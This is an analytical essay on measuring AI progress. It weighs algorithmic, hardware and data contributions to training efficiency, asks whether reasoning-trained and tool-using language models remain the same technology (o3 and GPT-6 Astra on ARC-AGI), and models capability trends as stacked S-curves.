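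The transformer's measured advantage over an LSTM depends on which model's compute is fixed, as well as on the amount. On the published curves, an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP performs as well as a transformer trained with roughly a fourteenth as much compute. But an LSTM would need something like 37 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP. The second ratio is larger because that comparison falls further along the curves, where the gap between the models is wider.

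By contrast, as compute grew, transformers with and without the four later changes improved at nearly the same rate, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gains from those changes as independent of scale. The fitted exponents did differ slightly, at 0.093 and 0.089, and over a million-fold increase in compute that difference would nearly double the gain.

### Reconstructing a decade of gains

Gundlach and colleagues found a second improvement whose benefit depends on scale, the switch from Kaplan scaling to Chinchilla scaling. Both are rules for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, a budget with 100 times as much compute should go to a model about 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow about equally, or about 10 times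 each. The loss in efficiency from following Kaplan scaling is small near the scales where Kaplan and colleagues did their experiments, and it grows at larger scales.

They extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and reconstructed a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Switching from LSTMs to transformers scaled by the Kaplan rule contributed a factor of 352, and rebalancing data and model size contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else, including mixture-of-experts designs, contributed a factor of about 2.6.

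Because the factors multiply, a fair comparison has to use their logarithms. By that measure, the two improvements that depend on scale make up 88% of the total, and the change of architecture alone makes up 72%. The decade then looks more like one big change that gained value as computing power grew than like a steady stream of discoveries.

The figure of 3,360 is too uncertain to rely on. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Using an earlier version of the results, Epoch AI put the total at over 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

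The test may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers but almost no time on LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. However, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which could understate the gap because transformers are thought to have a greater advantage on long passages.

The comparison with Ho and colleagues isn't exact either. Gundlach and colleagues treat the 22,000-fold gain as covering 2012 to 2023, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, but Ho and colleagues dated it from 2014. At a doubling every eight months, the gain over the full eleven years would be more than 90,000-fold, and the unexplained factor would be closer to 28. The experiments give good evidence that an architecture's value depends on scale, but they don't confirm the original estimate.

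### The same history, fast or flat

If some gains grow with scale, the measured speed of progress depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, changing only the amount of compute, which increases each time. The model's efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but it shows no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer, because it is always about twice as efficient as one.

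Both descriptions are correct, because nobody discovered anything after the first year, but every increase in compute made the old discovery more valuable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, argues that this effect accounts for much of Ho and colleagues' result. It calls this confusing, because the estimate would rise year after year even if the algorithms stayed the same.

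This is a serious problem for forecasts that multiply the growth of compute by a separate growth rate for algorithms. Efficiency relative to a 2012 model could keep growing exponentially without any improvement over today's models.

### Where hardware ends and algorithms begin

Hardware seems the easiest to separate, because one can count chips and look up their prices. It is harder to decide whether to credit hardware or algorithms when engineers make the chips work well.

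*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become congested and utilization drops to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software and bring utilization back to 60%. They might reasonably report a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who had already counted all the new chips at 60% would count that gain twice by adding the reported gain.

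Lower-precision arithmetic causes the same difficulty. A new chip may multiply less precise numbers much faster, but a company has to change its training method to use those numbers without making the model worse. Because the gain requires both the chip and the new method, any division of it between hardware and algorithms is a convention.

The nanoGPT speedrun, the public contest in which 21 innovations made training 15 times as fast, avoids some of these difficulties. Participants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a network to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. Ecosyste.ms' *modded-nanogpt*, a copy of the project's records, lists a starting time of 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record was 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn. *NanoGPT Speedrun*, an AI-generated summary of the project, now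 puts the record at under 90 seconds, which would be a thirtyfold improvement on the starting time.

Since the chips and the text collection stay the same, the gain comes from dozens of small software changes, including a new optimizer called Muon, extra connections between layers, and lower-precision arithmetic in one part of the network. Participants had not published many of the most recent changes elsewhere, so estimates based on research papers may miss such improvements.

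But the contest measures time, while Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations. A program that keeps the chips busier saves time without saving operations. One participant gained 9% just by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the standard software library. The size of the gains also depends on the baseline, because an unpolished first attempt leaves a lot of room for improvement. Gains from using the chips more fully are also limited, because a program can't use more than 100% of a chip.

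A newer version of the contest fixes the model and its architecture as well as the data. Prime Intellect had AI agents compete in it by searching for better optimizers over about 10,000 training runs. The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they had few new ideas and needed records set by people to keep improving. The contest shows that many small software gains can add up in a model with 124 million weights, but they might not add up to as much in a model a thousand times larger.

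### Is it mostly the data?

Several writers think this attention to algorithms is misplaced. Jack Morris put the case most strongly in a 2025 Freethink essay, *There are no new ideas in AI*. The essay counts four breakthroughs: deep networks, transformers trained on text, training on human ratings, and reasoning. Morris argues that the underlying methods mostly existed by the 1990s, and that each breakthrough came when researchers began to use a new source of data at scale. The sources were, in order, ImageNet, the web, people's judgements of what makes a good answer, and programs that check answers automatically.

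An older essay, Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, tried to quantify a similar idea. It covered six well-known successes from 1994 to 2015, including Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov and IBM's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* On average, the successes came about 18 years after their main algorithms were published but less than three years after their key datasets became available.

Those averages are suggestive, but the author chose which successes to include and which algorithm to date each one from. The essay describes a 2014 image-recognition program as a variant of a method from 25 years earlier, which ignores the improvements researchers made in between. Faster computers also arrived shortly before most of these successes, so the same reasoning would credit them.

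Morris also says that people built on the web's data because transformers "unlocked" it. If so, the breakthrough needed both, and one could equally well list four new methods. As evidence that the method hardly matters, Morris cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different architecture until it performed about as well as a transformer on the same data. This shows that two good designs can perform about equally well, but Gundlach and colleagues also trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data, and those did not perform equally well.

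*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) makes the narrower claim that better data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Its main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which is far better than Meta's Llama 2 even though the two have almost the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 learned largely from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger dataset with a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which is much closer to what benchmarks test.

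Millidge admits that the argument rests on experience rather than detailed evidence. The comparison also changes several things at once, since Qwen3's dataset is larger as well as better. But Millidge proposes a good test, holding compute fixed while combining old and new training recipes with old and new datasets, to see whether the recipe or the dataset makes more difference.

### Crossing recipes with datasets

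Patel and Han published a very similar experiment in September 2026, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a publicly available recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully documented model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ran from pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by software to remove poor material. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

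Over the six years, better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. This supports Millidge's view, at least for small models and this kind of test.

As with the ablations, the gains were smaller together than apart. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives about 44. But when Patel and Han compared the oldest recipe and dataset with the newest, efficiency had improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a fixed bonus for each recipe and each dataset accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. That shows that good data usually helps whatever the recipe, but not that the gains in compute can be multiplied. Each combination in that part of the analysis also had only one training run.

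The choice of test also affects the result. The Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the Reddit pages from the year before. Patel and Han think this is because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The ranking might be different on a programming test. The choice of test may also explain why Gundlach and colleagues found that better data could account for so little of the gains. They measured how well models predict a fixed collection of web text, and training on exam-like questions may do little to improve those predictions.

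Scale could change the balance in either direction. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit a lot from careful data selection, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, though the researchers who ran it claimed a factor of 10 for their own dataset. Patel and Han also suspect that their experiment understates what recipes contribute. Much research on model design aims to prevent large training runs from failing, and such improvements add almost nothing to small runs that would have succeeded anyway.

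Producing training data can also take compute that goes uncounted. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with about 3% of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT, whose outputs DistilBERT needed.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to separate the gains in one case. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a program called nanochat can now train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a fall of about 600-fold. The essay suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from software that uses the hardware better, and 8 from better data. The author chose these factors to multiply to 600, and nobody has yet checked them by swapping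 the parts one at a time.

### Which separations hold

The amount of arithmetic is fairly easy to separate from everything else, provided that keeping the chips busy isn't also counted as a separate engineering gain. Below about 10¹⁹ FLOP, experiments can separate the effect of a better dataset from that of a better recipe on a given test, and can measure how much a single change to a transformer helps. They can't divide the total gain into shares, because the gains measured separately multiply to more than the gain from all the changes together.

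Gains from algorithms and scale can't be separated for the transformer, the most important change of architecture in the period, because its contribution depends on how much compute people use. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress is therefore a further gain from larger computers. Applying this result to the amounts of compute companies now use is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues took 10²⁵ FLOP as typical of leading models in 2024, a million times as much as Patel and Han used in their largest runs.

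This matters for any forecast of what would happen if compute stopped growing. The earlier example assumed that better algorithms would still triple effective compute every year. That would be right if the threefold gain came entirely from better data or from changes that work at any scale, but if it came entirely from an architecture that becomes more valuable as models grow, effective compute would stop growing too. Epoch AI thinks both explanations are important. It notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

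## When a language model gains reasoning training and tools, is it still the same technology?

Researchers can measure how much a change improves a model, even when they can't tell which component caused the improvement. But no experiment can show whether the improved model is still a language model, because that depends on what people agree to call one. If a company's model reaches some goal after being given a calculator and a search engine, a sceptic can say it is no longer a language model, and the company can say it still is. A claim that language models are a dead end can't be scored until both sides agree on what counts as one.

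### Six additions to GPT-3

A sceptic who said in 2022 that language models would never lead to AGI would certainly have included GPT-3, because OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

Instruction tuning came next. For InstructGPT, in early 2022, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, then adjusted it using a second model that had learned which answers people prefer. Strictly speaking, this goes beyond text prediction, because the answer people like best may not be the most probable continuation. But ChatGPT was trained in a similar way, and sceptics still treated it as the standard language model. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, called it the "poster chatbot" of an approach that would "soon flame out".

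Reasoning training adjusts the same weights again, this time using scores for correct answers. Whether the result counts as the same technology depends on why a sceptic expected language models to hit a limit. Reasoning training changes what the sceptic objected to if they thought that imitating text could never teach a system to get things right. But if they thought that neural networks can't handle rules and variables, the objection still applies, because a reasoning model is still a neural network.

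With code execution, the model writes a program, ordinary software runs it, and the output goes back into the text the model reads. Someone who said in 2022 that language models can't reliably multiply large numbers could still be right about the network, even though the product now multiplies them correctly. Search similarly lets the product supply facts that the network may not reliably recall. A sceptic in 2022 could have foreseen this, because OpenAI had trained a model called WebGPT to use a web browser in 2021.

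Memory is harder to classify. A language model retains nothing between runs, so every chatbot that remembers the start of a conversation already relies on software outside the network to store information and put it back into the model's input. Saving notes for later conversations extends that arrangement, and it is hard to say at what point it becomes a new technology.

Finally, companies run many copies of a model together. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* quotes xAI's description of Grok 4 Heavy, which runs "several independent agents in parallel" and then has them check one another's outputs. If all the agents use the same weights, a sceptic could fairly call this just more computation. But a sceptic who had said that language models can't catch their own mistakes would have to consider whether a group of agents can catch them.

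A sceptic's reason for predicting a limit is a better guide to the technology's boundary than the name "language model". Someone who predicts a limit because the model lacks some part should say whether the prediction still holds if engineers supply that part from outside the model.

### What the additions were worth in 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated the value of such additions as compute-equivalent gains. In one example, verification, a model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second copy, fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions, picks one. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights and a verifier did better than one with 175 billion weights and no verifier. The larger version took about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier improved performance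 by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running it, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, over 130 on some other language tests, none on many | 1 |
| Calculator, search engine, calendar and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | 1 |
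| Web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on a question-answering test | 1 |
| Looking up similar text while predicting | Over 43 on one text collection, less on others | Under 1.1 |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | 10 |
| Choosing among 100 answers (verification) | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 |
| An agent that tries code, reflects and tries again (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 |

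Any extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original training. These additions were cheap to develop, though some were expensive to use.

The figures were rough to begin with, and they describe models much weaker than today's. Davidson and colleagues relied on the papers that introduced each technique rather than running experiments themselves, and researchers introducing a technique have good reason to choose tests on which it does well. Most of the gains are also narrow. A calculator doesn't improve a model's French, for example, while more training compute tends to help with nearly everything. Some techniques work only on models that are already large, so a technique's value depends on the model it is added to.

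The measure can be unreliable when the original model improves very slowly with scale, because even a modest gain in its score then converts into an enormous amount of compute. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning a language model on scientific papers, and chose its final answers by majority vote among its attempts. Davidson and colleagues calculated that these changes produced a compute-equivalent gain of 1,200,000 on a test of competition mathematics. They thought some of their estimates were implausibly high and suspected that the relationship they had assumed between compute and scores was the cause.

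Saying that a tool is worth 20 times as much compute assumes that a large enough language model would have reached the same score without the tool. Many sceptics were claiming that no amount of compute would get a plain language model to certain scores. If they were right, the gain at those scores is undefined, so an estimate of this kind can't settle the dispute.

### Chollet and the o3 preview

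In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. GPT-3 had scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. François Chollet, who created the test, wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results."

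Chollet thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves one and the model applies it. This can make the model very good at familiar tasks, but the model can't combine old programs into a new one for an unfamiliar task. He believed o3 could do this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning written in ordinary language, probably with another model judging which were promising. On this account, plain language models had been a dead end for ARC-AGI-1, and o3 was a different kind of system.

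He admitted he was speculating about how o3 worked. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described the o models as still "just" large language models, with reinforcement learning added. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* infers from one of OpenAI's graphs that o3 had about ten times as much reasoning training as o1. If so, much of the improvement from o1 to o3 could have come from more of the same training.

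The test doesn't show who was right. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The model scored 75.7% when it generated 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% when it generated 1,024, which took 172 times the compute. Some procedure had to turn those samples into an answer, and it may not have been part of the network. OpenAI later confirmed that it released a different version of o3 to the public.

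People had also put the search outside the model. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports that Jeremy Berman had reached 53% by combining Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a code interpreter and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the best. It's unclear how much of that score to credit to Claude, because simple trial and error by computer had reached up to 50% years earlier, according to ARC Prize.

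Chollet and McAleese could agree on every detail of o3 and still disagree about whether the sceptic of 2022 was right. Chollet would say that the sceptic was right and OpenAI had to change course, while McAleese could disagree because OpenAI built o3 by training a language model further. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* follows Chollet's division and lists "Base LLMs" separately from reasoning systems.

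### Marcus and the code around the model

Marcus treats a language model as a different technology once it gains tools, but not when it gains only reasoning training. In *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, he calls reasoning models the "newest variant" of language models, so he counts their failures against language models. But his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* counts the success of two reasoning models in favor of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbols. These positions are consistent only if the models that failed had no tools, and if Marcus is willing to count a failure by a model with tools against neurosymbolic AI.

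Marcus later applied the same test to Claude Code. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he calls it "NOT a pure LLM" and points to a 3,167-line section of its code, mostly explicit if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He adds that whenever a model calls code, symbolic AI is doing an important part of the work. In a 2001 book he had already argued for combining neural networks with symbolic AI, so he didn't invent this category to fit Claude Code.

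But nearly all software consists of explicit rules. A commenter on the essay recalled that OpenAI had used simple text matching to check GPT-3's output for unacceptable material. If such a filter is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, companies have hardly ever sold a pure language model, and no product could show whether pure language models are a dead end. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe the approach as integrating neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which leaves open how much of the reasoning has to be symbolic.

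As with Astra's notes, it matters who writes the rules. Scientific American quotes Sutton as saying that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". A harness fits that description, but a program that a model writes to solve a puzzle doesn't. Marcus can claim both as symbolic AI, while Sutton's objection applies only to the harness.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 using two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

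The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It provides everything needed to solve each game, but the model has to decide what to write in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and replaces the record of the game with a shorter version when the record gets too long (compaction). Neither harness lets the model run code.

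| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but comparing both harnesses at the maximum level narrows the gap only slightly, from 37 points to about 36. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. There should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the rest of the gain probably came from how the harness handled the history of the game. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every level, at $17,000 to $24,000 for the whole test, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

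OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again every turn. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness began deleting the oldest parts of this record once it passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

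Two descriptions of this comparison fit the facts. Someone who thinks language models lack a working memory can say the Provider Adapter added one. OpenAI can answer that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so the Standard harness took that reasoning away.

Both numbers measure the model together with its harness. Even the Standard harness is software that turns each game into text, stores the notes and determines how much of the past the model receives. Without it, Astra couldn't play a game of more than one move, because it would have no record of the previous move. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. That is a reasonable rule for a contest, but the other column better shows what a customer can do with Astra.

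ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, which does allow code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize credits those results to the model and its tools together, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

Comparisons between models can go wrong for the same reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the Standard harness, but The Next Web reports that it completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. Strands Agents' *Our production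 SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims almost the same result for that company's own software. If those claims hold up, Astra is far ahead of Opus 5 when both use the Standard harness, but level with it when other harnesses are allowed.

### A bet on "Transformer-like" models

Some people have tried to define the boundary between technologies before knowing the result. The AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Manifold's prediction market *Is attention all you need?* mirrors the bet.

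The forecast has a date and a fairly clear goal, but the term "transformer-like" is ambiguous. Attention compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. To avoid this, some architectures, such as Mamba, use layers that keep a running summary of fixed size, as an LSTM does. Hybrid architectures mix the two kinds of layer. Jamba, which AI21 Labs released in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, so it is unclear whether it counts as transformer-like. It contains attention, the transformer's defining feature, but only in a small share of its layers.

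The mathematics makes the boundary even less clear. An attention layer calculates its output for word t as a weighted sum over the words so far,

y_t = Σ w(t,s) v_s

where v_s is a list of numbers representing word s, and w(t,s) is the weight that word s gets. In a transformer, the weights come from an exponential formula. Suppose a designer drops the exponential and sets w(t,s) = q_t · k_s, the product of one list of numbers for each word. The same output is then

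y_t = S_t q_t, where S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

S_t is a fixed-size table that the layer updates at each word. The same layer can be written as a form of attention, as in the first equation, or as a running summary, as in the second. Mamba's layers are more complicated, but some closely related layers can be rewritten in a similar way, so under a loose definition they could also count as transformer-like.

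One trader on Manifold asked how the bet would treat hybrids like Jamba, and another thought they should count if the added components wouldn't be breakthroughs on their own. Traders on a related Manifold question, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, asked whether Mamba was a transformer. The question's creator had decided that a result too close to call would count in the transformer's favour.

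Other questions have stricter definitions. Manifold's *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer* requires a replacement to have no attention layers, so Jamba could not qualify. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists in advance which modifications a transformer-like model may have. A forecaster could therefore win one of these bets and lose another on the same model.

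In August 2025, Manifold's traders gave transformer-like models a 56% chance of still leading, and in April 2026 they gave them 64%. On Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), 19 forecasters put the chance at 98%. Different readings of "transformer" may explain some of this gap, but so may the small number of forecasters on Metaculus and the weak incentives of Manifold's play money.

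Transformers seem likely to win. In June 2026, TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* still called the transformer "the reference architecture for serious AI". But the leading companies publish little about how their models are designed, so Frankle and Rush may have to guess whether the best model is a transformer.

A win for transformers would also be weak evidence about whether the sceptic of 2022 was right, because reasoning training, tools and memory can all change what a system does without changing its architecture. One Manifold trader stopped betting against transformers after concluding that researchers would work on reinforcement learning instead of looking for new architectures. Conversely, a new architecture might not look like a new technology. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting that someone will find an architecture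 as big an improvement on transformers as transformers were on LSTMs. If OpenAI used such an architecture in the next ChatGPT, transformers would have lost, but most users would think they were talking to a better language model.

### What 76% of researchers doubted

The most quoted evidence that experts see a dead end is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey accompanied a report that 24 researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. According to The Decoder, it had 475 respondents, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that 19% worked in companies.

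The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they could choose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI (2025) notes that only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body, and warns that this group was self-selected. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would be about 110 people.

The wording matters more, because "current AI approaches" could mean text prediction or everything AI companies were doing at the time, including the reasoning training that had produced o3 while the panel was at work. News reports interpreted the phrase differently. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the question as one about language models, while TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* describes the current approach as adding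 computing power and data to existing models.

"Scaling up" is just as ambiguous. Chollet wrote in his analysis of o3 that making the systems of 2019 to 2023 bigger was not enough and progress would need new ideas. He could have answered "very unlikely" and still regarded o3 as a breakthrough. An engineer at OpenAI could also have answered "unlikely", reasoning that the company finds new training methods every year and doesn't intend to rely on scaling alone. The survey result is good evidence that few of these researchers expected size alone to be enough, but it doesn't show how many thought AI companies were on the wrong path.

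### Writing a claim that someone can score

Anyone who claims that a technology is a dead end needs to specify the system, what developers may add to it, the goal and a date. For the system, "a transformer that developers first trained to predict text" is better than "a language model", because it at least makes clear which designs are excluded. They should also specify how to treat hybrids and models whose design is secret.

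The permitted additions should cover further training, memory, search, code and the number of copies, with a limit on spending. Without that limit, a result from the o3 preview would count the same whether it cost about $4,560 per puzzle or $26. The goal should be a named test with a passing score, or a job that an outsider can check.

The 2028 date is a compromise. If the technology misses the goal by then, that wouldn't prove it could never reach it, but success would disprove the claim. A date is still needed because without one the sceptic could never lose a bet by waiting.

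Suppose that when ARC-AGI-3 came out, a sceptic had predicted that no transformer would score 90% on it before the end of 2026. If the prediction allowed only ARC Prize's Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, it would still hold. If it allowed any software that manages the model's memory but doesn't run code, Astra's 99.9% would have refuted it in September, if Astra is a transformer, which OpenAI would have to confirm.

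## What happens to the overall trend when each component levels off

An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off. If several components of AI follow such curves at different times, AI as a whole can keep improving after some have leveled off, because others are still rising. The most discussed example is reasoning training, which arrived in 2024. Some researchers think it kept AI improving after the gains from bigger models and more data had begun to shrink. If so, the future of the trend depends on how much further reasoning training can improve AI and on whether another advance follows it.

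### Multiplying two S-curves

The standard S-curve is the logistic function σ(x), which the Epoch Capabilities Index also uses to convert ability into test scores. Here x stands for time. Growth in absolute terms begins to slow at the curve's inflection point, which comes at half the ceiling. Suppose an older component reaches its inflection point at time 4 and a newer one at time 8, and overall capability is their product, σ(x − 4) × σ(x − 8).

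| Time | Older component | Newer component | Product | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.000006 | |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | 49-fold |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 31-fold |
| 6 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 12-fold |
| 8 | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 4.7-fold |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.88 | 1.8-fold |

On an ordinary chart, the product climbs steeply between times 4 and 10, even though the older component is past its inflection point. On a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth is a straight line, the product's curve flattens from the beginning.

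Different spacing wouldn't fix this. As a share of its current size, σ(x) grows at a rate of 1 − σ(x), which starts near 1, reaches 0.5 at the inflection point and then approaches 0. When components multiply, these rates add, so the combined rate starts near 2 for two components, or near 10 for ten, and can only fall. A fixed set of components like these therefore can't produce steady exponential growth, let alone the faster growth that METR has measured in time horizons since 2024.

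### When new components keep arriving

A component may also have no effect until somebody invents it. In another made-up example, each component multiplies capability by 1 + 9σ(x − c), which rises from about 1 (no effect) to 10. A new component arrives every four time steps, so c is 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on. The table compares the case where components keep arriving with the case where the one at 12 is the last.

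| Period | Growth if new components keep arriving | Growth if the component at 12 is the last |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 3.0-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 10 to 12 | 3.3-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 12 to 14 | 3.0-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 14 to 16 | 3.3-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 16 to 18 | 3.0-fold | 1.01-fold |

Each component follows an S-curve and levels off, but when the curves are staggered, their total can look like a single exponential, almost straight on a logarithmic chart. This requires new components of roughly equal size to arrive at roughly equal intervals, and there is no guarantee that they will.

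It is also hard to tell from the total that growth is about to collapse. By time 12, just before the collapse, the series with no successor is only 14% below the other one, and measurements of AI capability are much less precise than that. Looking for a new component in its early stages would reveal more about whether the trend will last than studying the shape of the curve.

### Splitting ability into base and reasoning

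Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, applied this reasoning to METR's data. They modelled the 50% time horizon h of an AI system released on date d as

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here b is base ability (model size, data and ordinary fine-tuning), r is reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For a system without reasoning training, r is 0 and the last factor is 1. They multiply the base and reasoning terms because reasoning training needs a strong base model to work on, and then greatly improves what that model can do. In their preferred version, b and r both follow logistic curves.

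Ge and colleagues used 15 systems that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and estimated the curves from the systems' results on individual tasks. Base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. Reasoning ability would reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026, four months after they published. They don't say whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, but without one, their forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

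They also proved a theorem about the product of any number of identical logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, all the components grow exponentially and the total grows at their combined rate. After that, the total keeps growing, but as each component levels off, the total's growth rate falls by the amount that component contributed. After the last inflection point, the total stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

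The theorem shows how progress can continue after the component that started it levels off. It doesn't show how progress could speed up, because it assumes that all the components are growing from the start, as in the first table. The model fitted to the data can produce an acceleration, because its reasoning factor starts at 1 and rises later, like the components in the second example.

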